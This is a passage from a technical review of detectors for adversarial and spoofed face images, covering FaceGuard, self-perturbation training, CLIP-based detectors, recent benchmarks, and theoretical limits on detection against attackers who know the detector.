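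Detection depends heavily on how the attacks are grouped. The single network detected 63.89% of attacks overall, while four branches with random groups detected only 53.95%. Grouping the attacks by k-means raised detection to 89.67%, and adding the shared layers brought it to 94.73%. Using the three named categories with shared layers gave 92.44%, so most of the gain comes from separating very different attacks, and the clustering adds a little more.

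UniFAD covers a broader range of attacks than FaceGuard, but it misses 7.44% of adversarial faces, compared with 0.09% for FaceGuard with its original training. FaceGuard would be the better choice for someone who only has to check uploaded files for adversarial changes. Running both detectors and flagging a photo if either gives a high score would catch more attacks, but the false alarm rate could double to 0.4%.

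The 94.73% also refers to attack types that UniFAD saw in training. In a separate experiment, Deb and colleagues held out eight of the 25 types, trained on the other 17 and repeated this with three different selections. UniFAD detected 80.68% of attacks from the unseen types on average, so its miss rate rose from about 5% to 19%. FaceGuard, retrained on the same 17 types, detected 44.13%. Those averages cover all three attack categories, so they do not show how either system did on unseen adversarial attacks.

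Each selection held out about a third of the attack types from each of the four groups, so when a mask type was held out, the training set still contained other spoofs. The experiment therefore measures how well UniFAD handles new types from known groups. An entirely new group would probably be harder, as the old FaceGuard detector's 0.58% on spoofs suggests.

### Newer benchmarks

Benchmarks now have rules about which attacks may appear in training. *FeatureLens* (2025), which studies general images, uses 16 pairings in which the training and test attacks never overlap. For faces, UniAttackData applies two physical attacks and 12 digital ones, six of them adversarial, to each of 1,800 people. One of its tests holds out physical attacks and another holds out digital ones (*Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, 2025).

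*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger successor, with nearly 700,000 videos of 2,875 people and 54 attack types, 16 of them adversarial. Every person appears with every attack type, so a detector cannot do well by learning which faces tend to belong to attacks. Two of the tests roughly separate the effect of new faces from the effect of new attack methods. The first uses people who were not in training but keeps the attack types the same. The second keeps the people and changes the attack methods, and its test set includes about 83,000 adversarial videos made with methods absent from training.

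A third test measures how well detectors trained on simple attacks recognise advanced ones. The training set contains printed and replayed photos, digital edits and adversarial faces, and the test set contains 3D masks and faces made by diffusion models. Because the test set has no adversarial faces, even the top-ranked detector might be unable to recognise new adversarial attacks.

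## Detectors trained on altered real faces or built on pretrained encoders

FaceGuard's generator needs a face matcher to train against, and its losses discourage large changes such as warps and new hair colours. Two other kinds of detector don't use a generator. Wang's team train theirs on real faces with hand-designed noise added, so they need no attack images or matcher. Zhang and colleagues start from CLIP, a large model trained on ordinary photos and their captions, and their detector needs only a little further training.

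### Three noise patterns

Wang's team call their added noise a self-perturbation. It only has to resemble the traces that attacks leave, not fool a matcher. During training, they keep half the real faces unchanged and add a self-perturbation to the other half, which they label "adversarial".

Two of the patterns imitate gradient attacks. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the software draws a random strength $\alpha$ between −5 and 5 grey levels and a random direction $r_{ij}$ with one value per colour. The noise is

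$$\eta_{ij}=\alpha\,r_{ij}$$

In the point-wise pattern, every pixel gets its own noise. In the block-wise pattern, the same noise fills a random neighbourhood around the pixel. For one colour in a 4 × 4 patch, the two might look like this, in grey levels:

$$\text{point-wise}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&4&-5\\-2&5&0&2\\1&-4&-3&5\\-5&2&3&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{block-wise}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&-2&-2\\4&4&-2&-2\\4&4&3&3\\-5&-5&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

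The software randomly picks one of the two patterns or their sum, then clips the result to ±5 grey levels. Point-wise noise distributed uniformly over that range has an $L_2$ norm of about 3.1 at FaceGuard's image resolution, almost the same as the 3.0 that FaceGuard's generator can use without a penalty.

The third pattern imitates attacks made by generative networks. Wang's team expected these attacks to leave small, soft-edged patches of the wrong colour around the eyes, nose and mouth, because matchers rely on those areas. The software creates similar patches in four steps:

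1. It applies a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel.
2. It uses facial landmarks to outline the area containing the eyes, nose tip and mouth.
3. Within this area, it keeps the pixels with a filter value above 50 and selects between 1.6% and 4% of them at random.
4. At the selected pixels, it adds patches of gradually changing colour, 2 to 25 pixels on each side, with a maximum change of 10 to 70 grey levels.

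(The paper's pseudocode keeps the pixels below 50 in step 3. That would favour smooth skin and contradicts the main text, so it is probably a misprint.)

The colour patches are much stronger than the other noise. A 10 × 10 pixel patch that changes every value by 40 grey levels has an $L_2$ size of about 2.7, and two such patches together exceed FaceGuard's allowance. The detector therefore trains on some changes that FaceGuard's generator is trained to avoid.

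Wang's team compared the patterns by training a plain Xception network on each separately and testing it on CelebA-HQ. The figures are AUCs in percent, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. AMT-GAN is a privacy tool that transfers a makeup style to the whole face.

| Test attack | Trained on point-wise noise | Trained on block-wise noise | Trained on colour patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6 | 81.4 | 65.5 |
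| TIM | 64.5 | 98.9 | 70.7 |
| TIPIM | 68.6 | 81.7 | 68.0 |
| AdvMakeup | 50.8 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| AMT-GAN | 50.1 | 62.3 | 78.0 |

Each pattern helps most with the attacks it resembles. Point-wise noise helps the network detect FGSM but is useless against the two makeup attacks, while block-wise noise helps it detect the smoother perturbations of TIM. The detector trains on no attack images, but its designers needed a rough knowledge of what existing attacks look like to create the patterns.

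### Average and maximum pooling

A makeup attack may leave obvious traces in only one part of the face. Xception turns a 256 × 256 pixel photo into a 7 × 7 grid of features, with each cell centred on an area about 37 pixels wide. Wang's team compute a value $u_k$ for each of the 49 cells and keep the highest, which is called max pooling. The network normally averages the cells and computes its output from the average.

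Suppose that a positive value means "adversarial", that 48 cells have a value of −3, and that one abnormal cell has a value of 3. Averaging gives

$$\bar u=\frac{48\cdot(-3)+3}{49}\approx-2.88$$

which a sigmoid converts to an adversarial score of about 0.05. That is hardly different from the score of a photo in which all 49 cells have a value of −3. The maximum is 3, which gives a score of about 0.95. With averaging, the abnormal cell would need a value above 144 to push the score past 0.5.

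(Wang's paper labels real faces 1 and gives each photo two outputs, one per class, without specifying how the maximum treats them. The example follows the paper's stated aim, which is to flag a photo if any cell looks abnormal.)

Max pooling raises the risk of false alarms because any of a real face's 49 cells can trigger one. If each cell independently had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the detection threshold, about 4.8% of real faces would trigger a false alarm. Neighbouring cells are not independent, so the actual rate would be lower. An operator who calibrates the threshold on the final scores of real photos automatically accounts for this effect.

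### A tighter boundary around real faces

A detector trained on real and self-perturbed faces may accept an image that resembles neither. Suppose one feature is close to 0 for real faces and close to 5 for self-perturbed ones. A boundary at 2.5 separates the two groups, but an attack that moves the feature to −6 would pass as real.

To reduce this risk, Wang's team use a method called virtual outlier synthesis. The software fits a normal distribution to the features of real faces, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. It then samples points $v$ where the density is below a small limit $c$:

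$$p(v;\hat\mu,\hat\Sigma)<c$$

In the example, with a standard deviation of 1, these outliers might lie below −3 and above 3. A small extra network $g$ learns to give high values to outliers and low values to the features $h$ of real faces, using the loss

$$\mathcal L_{out}=\mathbb E_v\big[\ln(1+e^{-g(v)})\big]+\mathbb E_h\big[\ln(1+e^{g(h)})\big]$$

This is binary cross-entropy with outliers in place of adversarial faces. The total training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus 0.1 times this term. The final adversarial score does not use $g$, so the extra loss can help only by changing the features that $g$ shares with the classifier.

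Two experiments in the paper together show how much each component contributes. All four versions in this table were trained on the self-perturbations, and the figures are AUCs on CelebA-HQ, in percent.

| Pooling | Outlier loss | AdvMakeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | no | 89.8 | 81.9 |
| Average | yes | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Maximum | no | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| Maximum | yes | 96.6 | 89.7 |

Max pooling makes a clear difference. The outlier loss adds almost nothing with average pooling and a little over one point with max pooling. That one-point gain could be chance, because the paper gives only one result per version.

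The self-perturbations matter more than either component. When Wang's team trained the otherwise unchanged design on FGSM images instead, the AUC fell to 72.4% on TIM, 66.1% on TIPIM and about 51% to 52% on the makeup attacks.

### Results on ten attacks

The full detector was not trained on any of the ten attacks in the main test. For each attack, Wang's team compared 1,000 adversarial faces with 1,000 real ones.

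| Attacks | Face dataset | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight gradient attacks | LFW | 99.7–100 |
| Eight gradient attacks | CelebA-HQ | 91.7–99.7 |
| AdvMakeup | CelebA-HQ | 96.6 |
| AMT-GAN | CelebA-HQ | 89.7 |

The lowest score on a gradient attack is 91.7%, for TIPIM. Most of the competing detectors did much worse on the makeup attacks. One, which detects synthetic faces by comparing a photo with a reconstruction of it, came close on AMT-GAN with 88.2% but scored only 52.5% on AdvMakeup. Wang's team conclude that methods for detecting synthetic faces do not carry over to adversarial ones. That conclusion seems too broad given the AMT-GAN result.

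The paper gives no detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate, but the AUC does set an upper limit. The detection rate can only stay the same or rise as the operator accepts more false alarms, so at a false alarm rate $f$

$$\text{detection rate}\le\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-f}$$

At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the detector can detect at most 89.8% of AMT-GAN faces and 91.8% of TIPIM faces from CelebA-HQ. The actual rates could be much lower.

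The results on gradient attacks also need some caution, because perturbations limited to five grey levels rarely fool ArcFace. In the appendix, with the match threshold set for 0.1% FAR, success rates range from 0.01% for FGSM (about one of the 7,484 faces) to 1.72% for DIM (about 129 faces). The main text puts the success rate below 1%, which is correct only at the 1% FAR threshold. The faces in the detection test came from attacks with smaller steps, which may have been slightly more successful, but the near-perfect AUCs still mainly measure detection of failed attacks. The appendix does not give success rates for TIPIM or the makeup attacks.

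The same appendix covers visible accessories on photos from another dataset, VGGFace2. The AUC was 99.8% for stickers, 98.6% for face masks and 92.4% for glasses. The colour patches probably helped, since they also create conspicuous changes on the face.

### Why the detector fails on another dataset

Wang's team give no figure for how badly their LFW-trained detector did on CelebA-HQ. They suggest that CelebA-HQ is harder because its photos have a higher resolution and more varied backgrounds. The detector may also have learned how much fine detail is normal in LFW photos, so that noise of five grey levels stands out in them but looks like ordinary texture in sharper photos.

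The training method works on many kinds of image, even though a detector trained on one kind may not work on another. With only the two gradient patterns, detectors reached AUCs of 94.4% to 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% to 99.3% on ImageNet. Wang's team therefore call the method "domain-agnostic".

This weakness is easier to fix than it would be in most detectors. An operator with a new type of camera can retrain the detector on its own real photos without generating any attacks, and the published version needed only five passes through the training data. Retraining is less practical for a service that receives photos from thousands of phones and editing apps.

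More varied training photos may also help. In the 2025 competition described by Tremoço and colleagues, entrants trained their detectors on CelebA and LFW, and the organisers tested them on a private collection of good-quality photos similar to those in visa applications. The winning detector, PerturbationNet, still ranked adversarial images above clean ones almost perfectly. But unlike Wang's detector, it had trained on ten types of attack.

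### Adapting CLIP to adversarial faces

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained them together on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its own caption receive similar embeddings. To use CLIP as a detector, one compares a photo's embedding $f$ with the embeddings of two short texts, $w_a$ for "adversarial" and $w_c$ for "clean":

$$P(\text{adversarial})=\frac{e^{s(f,w_a)/T}}{e^{s(f,w_a)/T}+e^{s(f,w_c)/T}}$$

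Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and the temperature $T$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. At $T=0.01$, an image whose similarity to "adversarial" is 0.03 higher than its similarity to "clean" scores 0.95.

Captions describe what is in a photo, and a faint perturbation does not change that, so training on captions does little to make the original CLIP separate perturbed photos from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues make two small additions to CLIP and leave its encoders' weights unchanged.

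The first addition is an adapter, a small network of two layers that adjusts the image embedding:

$$f^*=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(fW_1)\,W_2+(1-\alpha)f$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the trainable weights. The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the original embedding remains, and at $\alpha=0$ the adapter has no effect. The adapter's 0.59 million weights would fit a first layer that reduces an embedding from 768 numbers to 384 and a second that restores it to 768.

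The second addition replaces the fixed wording of the texts with learned prompts:

$$t=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_N[\text{class}]$$

Each $[V]$ is a vector of 768 numbers that takes the place of a word. Training adjusts these numbers directly, so they need not match any real word. The last position contains the class name, "clean" or "adversarial". The reported 0.012 million trainable values correspond to 16 such vectors.

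The fusion model uses both the adapter and the prompts. An attention layer lets the image and text features influence each other, and the model then takes a weighted average of the scores from the adapter and the prompts. The paper does not give the weights.

Zhang and colleagues trained their detector as an ordinary classifier on labelled clean and adversarial faces, although they describe the aim as learning what clean images have in common so that anything else stands out. The training set had 1,999 clean faces and 1,000 adversarial faces from each of eight gradient attacks, about four times as many adversarial faces as clean ones.

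On most of the attacks used in training, the fusion model's accuracy was about 99.87%, compared with 99.84% for the adapter alone and 99.51% for the prompts alone. The adapter evidently accounts for nearly all of the fusion model's accuracy. The pretrained encoder also helps, since a conventional ResNet-18 reached 97.92% on FGSM, where the fusion model reached 99.87%. The paper includes no separate tests of the adapter or the prompts on unseen attacks, where the fusion might be more useful.

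### From one attack to seven others

Zhang and colleagues then trained the fusion model on one attack at a time and tested it on the other seven. Accuracy was at least 98% in 49 of the 56 combinations. The remaining seven combinations all involved TIPIM, either in training or in testing.

They also repeated the experiment with a limit of ten grey levels instead of five. The table gives accuracy on TIPIM, with macro-F1 in brackets, both in percent.

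| Training attack | Limit of 5 grey levels | Limit of 10 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.47 (84.39) | 99.67 (98.76) |
| PGD | 96.51 (89.12) | 99.67 (98.76) |
| DIM | 98.28 (94.11) | 99.84 (99.39) |
| TIM | 99.09 (96.69) | 99.91 (99.65) |

TIPIM's faint perturbations and different noise pattern explain the lower results better than a difference between "physical" and digital perturbations, which is Zhang and colleagues' explanation. TIPIM edits the image file, so its perturbations are digital too. The difficulty almost disappears when both the training and test perturbations are stronger. The noise pattern probably matters as well, since training on TIM works much better than training on FGSM.

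The results at ten grey levels are also more relevant to security, because gradient attacks fooled ArcFace far more often at that limit in Wang's tests. Zhang and colleagues do not name the matcher they attacked or report how often the attacks succeeded, so it is unclear whether the same applies to their images.

Accuracy and macro-F1 differ mainly because real faces make up only a small share of the test images, apparently about 7%. For a detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM, the table shows the results on 10,000 images with that share of real faces, assuming every error is a missed attack. It also shows how the same detector would do if half the images were real.

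| | 7% real | 50% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 700 | 5,000 |
| Adversarial faces | 9,300 | 5,000 |
| Missed attacks | 553 | 297 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| F1, real class | 71.7% | 97.1% |
| F1, adversarial class | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 84.3% | 97.0% |

The detector misses 5.9% of attacks in both columns. In the first column, however, 553 of the 1,253 images it classifies as real are attacks, which lowers the F1 score for the real class and therefore the macro-F1. An operator would need the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but the paper reports neither.

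### Comparison with FaceGuard

| | FaceGuard | Wang's detector | CLIP-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of altered training images | a generator that changes during training | noise patterns added to real faces | stored attacks |
| Matcher during training | FaceNet | none | a network to attack |
| Matcher in use | none | none | none |
| Localisation | purification mask | none tested | none tested |
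| Main published measure | accuracy | AUC | accuracy and macro-F1 |

Wang's detector is the easiest to train for a new source of photos. The CLIP-based detector needs few face images, but someone has to generate the attacks to train it on. Training adjusts only 0.15% of its weights, but an operator would have to run the whole network on every probe. That percentage implies roughly 400 million weights in total, over 170 times as many as in FaceGuard's detector.

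FaceGuard is the only one of the three that maps the altered regions. The 49 cell values in Wang's detector could serve as a coarse map, but they were not trained to match the altered regions. In a network as deep as Xception, each cell can also respond to parts of the photo far outside its own square.

The published scores do not show which detector is best. The attacks in the FaceGuard paper mostly defeated ArcFace, while Wang's gradient attacks mostly did not, and Zhang and colleagues tested no warps, makeup or attribute edits. Neither of the newer papers compares its detector with FaceGuard. A fair test would run all three detectors on the same successful attacks, including GFLM warps and AMT-GAN, and compare detection rates at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

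### Other pretrained encoders

Pretraining can also help with a much wider range of attacks. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark contains 54 attack types, also introduced HiPTune, a CLIP-based detector with a tree of learned prompts. The first level separates physical from digital attacks, and the lower levels cover narrower groups, such as pixel-level and semantic adversarial attacks. For each photo, HiPTune selects the most relevant prompt at each level and feeds it into the image encoder.

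In one test, Liu and colleagues left six types of adversarial attack out of training. The average of the false alarm and miss rates (ACER) was 25.90% for ResNet-50, 5.36% for CLIP and 1.26% for HiPTune. An image transformer without a text encoder had an ACER of 5.22%, so language probably contributed little to CLIP's advantage over ResNet-50.

Performance was much worse on the larger benchmark, where the test set included unseen methods from every attack category. HiPTune had an ACER of 14.26%, hardly better than the 15.23% of CDCN++, a convolutional network designed to detect printed photos and masks. CLIP had an ACER of 22.89%. CoOp, the prompt-learning method that Zhang and colleagues adapted, raised this to 43.14%, close to the 50% of random guessing. Learned prompts can therefore make generalisation worse. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*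 (2025) attributes the problem to conflicting training signals from physical and digital attacks and uses separate prompts for the two. *UniShield* (2026) instead links attack types to visible clues in a knowledge graph, so that the detector can base its decision on those clues.

*FaceCat* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model trained to generate faces as its encoder, instead of CLIP. It took features from five of the model's blocks, left the model unchanged and trained a small network on top. On 28 known types of adversarial and physical attack, it detected 94.64% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Without text prompts, it detected 92.74%.

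When they replaced the diffusion model with an ArcFace network, the system still detected 91.14%. This is surprisingly good given Deb and colleagues' conclusion that a matcher's features contain little that helps to detect attacks. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues trained on every attack type in the test, and half of the types were physical spoofs. (Their ACER figures are less reliable. One table gives 1.24% and two others 1.36%, but the two error rates they report average 1.74%.)

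Wan and Yang's VoteAlign also builds on CLIP, but its good results on general photos may not carry over to faces. Kilany and Mahfouz note that detectors designed for object recognition often fail in face verification.

### Diffusion images and semantic edits

The hardest attack to detect in the 2025 competition was a simple grid of black lines drawn over the face. The training data contained no such grids. One team's detector had an AUC of 0.989 overall but only 0.773 on the grids. The test contained no makeup attacks and none made with diffusion models.

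Several recent detectors have done well on diffusion images, but the images were mostly synthetic or swapped faces, not ones designed to fool a face matcher. *MFVLR* (2026), which also marks the forged regions, had an AUC of around 99% on images from diffusion models it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy was 82.31% when it was trained on one diffusion model and tested on a GAN. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes an encoder pretrained on real faces. After training on one early face-swapping method, the encoder detected images from 13 diffusion models better than other large encoders did.

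Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026) come closer to the problem in *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*. They use a diffusion model to make adversarial face patches less conspicuous, then look for the patches with image segmentation and perceptual hashing, which compares compact summaries of images. Their abstract reports an SSIM of 0.95 for this analysis, but SSIM measures how similar two images are, not how many patches the method would catch.

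Semantic attacks change something a person could describe, such as age, expression or pose. BoundStyle, the attack introduced in *StyleAT*, first finds the code $l$ from which an image generator $G$ can reproduce the photo. It then searches for a small change to the code that makes the result match the enrolled image $x_e$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\beta}\ s\big(G(l+\delta),\,x_e\big)$$

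The limit $\beta$ applies to the code, so the pixels can change a great deal. These changes are very different from the faint noise of the point-wise and block-wise patterns. The colour patches are a little more like these changes, but they do not imitate an older face or a turned head.

*StyleAT* also found signs that DiffPrivate, a semantic attack based on a diffusion model, adds faint pixel noise to its visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters made DiffPrivate, but not BoundStyle, much less successful. A detector that looks for noise might therefore catch DiffPrivate and miss BoundStyle, although the paper does not test this.

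As of September 2026, StyleAT's developers knew of no established defence against general semantic attacks on face recognition. They retrained the matcher, which raised its accuracy under attack by up to 28.6% for BoundStyle and 46.3% for DiffPrivate. They consider detection a useful addition to retraining but not a substitute for it, partly because beauty filters make similar edits, so rejecting every edited photo would turn away many legitimate users.

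## What can be guaranteed when the attacker knows the detector

Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard only with attacks on the matcher, and report none that also took the detector into account. Their good results, even on unseen attacks, therefore don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### Attacking the matcher or the whole system

An attack aimed only at the matcher succeeds if the matcher errs on the altered face. A detector-aware attack must use the same small perturbation to mislead the matcher and evade the detector. FaceGuard purifies flagged faces instead of rejecting them, so an attack on it also succeeds if the purified face still fails to match. More than a fifth of the attacked pairs still failed to match after purification, although the attacks were not designed to defeat the detector or the purifier.

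Attackers can know the matcher without knowing the defence. Kilany and Mahfouz define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the defence methods and the network's parameters. *StyleAT* adds a grey-box attacker, who has the undefended matcher but not the defence. This is the closest description of the attacker in the FaceGuard tests. Assuming that real attackers will know so little is risky. Deb and colleagues announced that they would publish their code and trained models, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends planning for adversaries who know the defences.

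Detectors that did well on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who took the detector into account, as Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. In the FaceGuard paper, the detector's accuracy fell to 50% when the generator trained directly against it, but both networks were still learning, so this result only hints at how the finished detector would do against such an attacker.

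### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting an adversarial image is hardly any easier than classifying it correctly if computing time doesn't matter. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier.

His detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a real image $x$ at size $\epsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ and gives it the right class.
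- It either rejects or correctly classifies every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

"Every image" includes whatever a detector-aware attacker could find. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $x_{adv}$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $x_{adv}$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's class.
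2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x_{adv}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class.

The search must succeed because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x_{adv}$, and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far $x'$ can be from the original:

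$$d(x,x')\le d(x,x_{adv})+d(x_{adv},x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The detector correctly classifies every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that it accepts, so the class of $x'$ is correct. If the detector is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ on 90% of images, the new classifier is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$ on at least 90%.

A one-dimensional example shows why the size is halved. Let Anna's photo be the number 0 and let $\epsilon=2$. The detector accepts numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 as Anna and numbers above 2.2 as Ben, and it rejects everything else. If an attacker moves the photo to 1, the search covers 0 to 2 and can return only Anna. If the attacker moves it to 1.5, the detector still rejects it, but the search now covers 0.5 to 2.5 and might return Ben.

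The search makes the classifier slow. If each value in a 160 × 160 colour photo can move by up to four grey levels in either direction, there are up to $9^{76{,}800}$ images to check, a number with more than 73,000 digits. More efficient searches exist, but when the detector is a neural network, none is guaranteed to find an accepted image in reasonable time.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different class to any other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose this detector accepted an image that had been altered by up to $\epsilon$ and that the classifier got wrong. The point halfway between that image and the original would be within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to give it both the wrong class and the right one, which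 is impossible. This detector is also slow, and it rejects unaltered images that lie close to another class.

### Using the theorem to check published results

Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's published results are plausible. The sum of the detector's false alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate is an upper limit on the share of images where the system fails. For one detector of Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the sum is 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, for changes of $L_2$ size up to 4.0. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists that is at least 56% accurate under attacks of size 2.0, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

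He examined 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best available at the time. Weak tests are a much more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough, since most of the developers had used only fixed attacks. Tests with detector-aware attacks can also be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues used such attacks, yet their detector for handwritten digits supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

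This check cannot be made from FaceGuard's results because Deb and colleagues give no common size limit for their six test attacks. It also cannot be made from a single AUC alone, which is the main measure for Wang's detector.

The theorem requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the area of a patch does not. If one change covers 1% of the image in the top left corner and another covers 1% in the bottom right, a single patch containing both must span nearly the whole image. The proof therefore does not apply to stickers or glasses when their size is measured by area.

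It also ignores computing time, which limits real attackers and defenders. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit both sides' resources and let the attacker submit any input, not just a slightly changed one. They prove that every learnable classification task has an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both. The defence includes a rule for flagging inputs. The proof does not show which of these exists for faces.

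### An extension to face matching

Tramèr's theorem concerns classifiers with a fixed set of classes, while a face matcher compares embeddings, often of people who were not in its training data. His proof doesn't cover face matchers, but much of the argument seems to carry over.

For any one enrolled image, the matcher sorts probes into "match" and "no match", so the theorem covers a matcher combined with a detector that can reject probes. Suppose this system matches a person's real probe and either rejects or still matches every altered version within $\epsilon$. If an attacker changes the probe by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search will find an accepted version, and that version must match. A detector that reliably stopped obfuscation at size $\epsilon$ would therefore yield a matcher, though possibly a slow one, that resists obfuscation at $\epsilon/2$. The same holds for impersonation if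 the system is also robust on different-person pairs.

The result is a match decision for one enrolled image, not a repaired embedding. Two accepted probes might both match Anna's enrolled photo while only one matches Ben's, so each enrolled image needs its own guarantee. Changing the match threshold also requires a new guarantee. If the attacker can alter the enrolled photo too, for example during registration, the distance has to include the changes to both photos.

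The factor of two disappears if the system purifies flagged faces, as FaceGuard does. Such a system always outputs a match or a non-match, so it is a matcher without a reject option. Claiming that it is robust at size $\epsilon$ therefore means claiming robust matching at the full $\epsilon$.

### Certified detection

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size can succeed undetected, whatever the attacker knows. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a limit on how quickly a classifier's output can change as its input changes. The paper's experiments use handwritten digits and general photos, not faces.

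A classifier $f$ with a vector of class scores as its output is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any two images,

$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2$$

With $L=1$, a perturbation of $L_2$ size 0.5 can move the score vector by at most 0.5. The margin $q(x)$ is the highest class score minus the second highest.

Suppose an attack changes the result from "cat" to "dog". The cat score was ahead by at least $q(x)$, and now the dog score is ahead by at least $q(x_{adv})$. The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least $q(x)+q(x_{adv})$. If the score vector moves by a distance $r$, the difference between two of its scores can change by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, which happens when one rises and the other falls equally. For an attack of size at most $\epsilon$, this gives

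$$q(x)+q(x_{adv})\le\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$$

The detector does not have access to the original image, but $q(x)$ cannot be negative, so every successful attack within the limit has a margin of at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$. A detector that flags all images with margins this small catches every such attack. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, it flags every image with a margin up to about 0.71.

The drawback is that many real images have small margins too. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design guarantees $L=1$. The second column shows the change per pixel value if the perturbation is spread evenly over the image.

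| Largest attack covered (ε) | Grey levels per value | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 100 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 58.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 100 | 95.0 |

Even the lowest false alarm rate is far too high for most face recognition systems. If one probe in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one in a hundred flagged probes would be adversarial. FaceGuard's generator can use perturbations of size 3.0 without a penalty, which is three times the largest size in the table. This comparison is rough because the images and networks differ.

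The true false alarm rates may be higher still. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also flagged images whose certified radius, the size of change that provably cannot alter the class, was below $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.3$, this older rule had a false alarm rate of 59.0%. But the certified radius is $q/(\sqrt2L)$, so both rules should flag the same images, and the paper does not explain why their rates differ. (Its discussion also gives 35% to 41% for the certified detector at $\epsilon=0.5$, but those figures belong to two approximate versions.)

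For ordinary networks, nobody has a useful value of $L$ that holds everywhere, so the approximate versions estimate it near each image. On ImageNet, one version detected every attack of size 0.1 against an image transformer, with a false alarm rate of 3.6%, but the proof covered only 63% of the attacks. Checking whether the proof covers a particular attack requires the original image, so an operator could not tell which probes had the guarantee.

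Zhang and colleagues also tested detector-aware attacks. None got past the approximate detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet both changed the class and escaped detection. A stronger attack might still do better where the proof does not apply.

Making the classifier more robust also helps the detector. After adversarial training, the false alarm rate of one approximate version of the detector on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 32.2% at $\epsilon=0.5$, while the detection rate stayed above 99%. This fits Tramèr's result that robust detection and robust classification are closely linked.

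A similar certificate for face matching is possible in principle, though Zhang and colleagues do not develop one. If embeddings have length 1 and the embedding network is $L$-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes the similarity to an enrolled image by at most $L\epsilon$. A successful obfuscation attack must then leave the similarity between $t-L\epsilon$ and the match threshold $t$, and the system could flag every probe in that range. With $t=0.36$ and $\epsilon=3.0$, the range extends to zero once $L$ reaches 0.12 and would then include many ordinary pairs of different people.

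### Detection as one layer

A detector can be useful without a guarantee. Many people who alter photos use existing software and may not know a detector is there, so the tests on fixed attacks are relevant to their photos.

However, detection cannot replace a robust matcher. *StyleAT* treats detection as a complementary defence against semantic attacks, because even a perfect detector shows only that somebody edited the photo, and the system must still identify the person in it.

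*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* likewise recommends judging the whole system, and lists rejecting adversarial inputs as one of several measures. Another is to use inputs that are inherently harder to manipulate. A passport office could do this by taking the photo itself instead of accepting an uploaded file.

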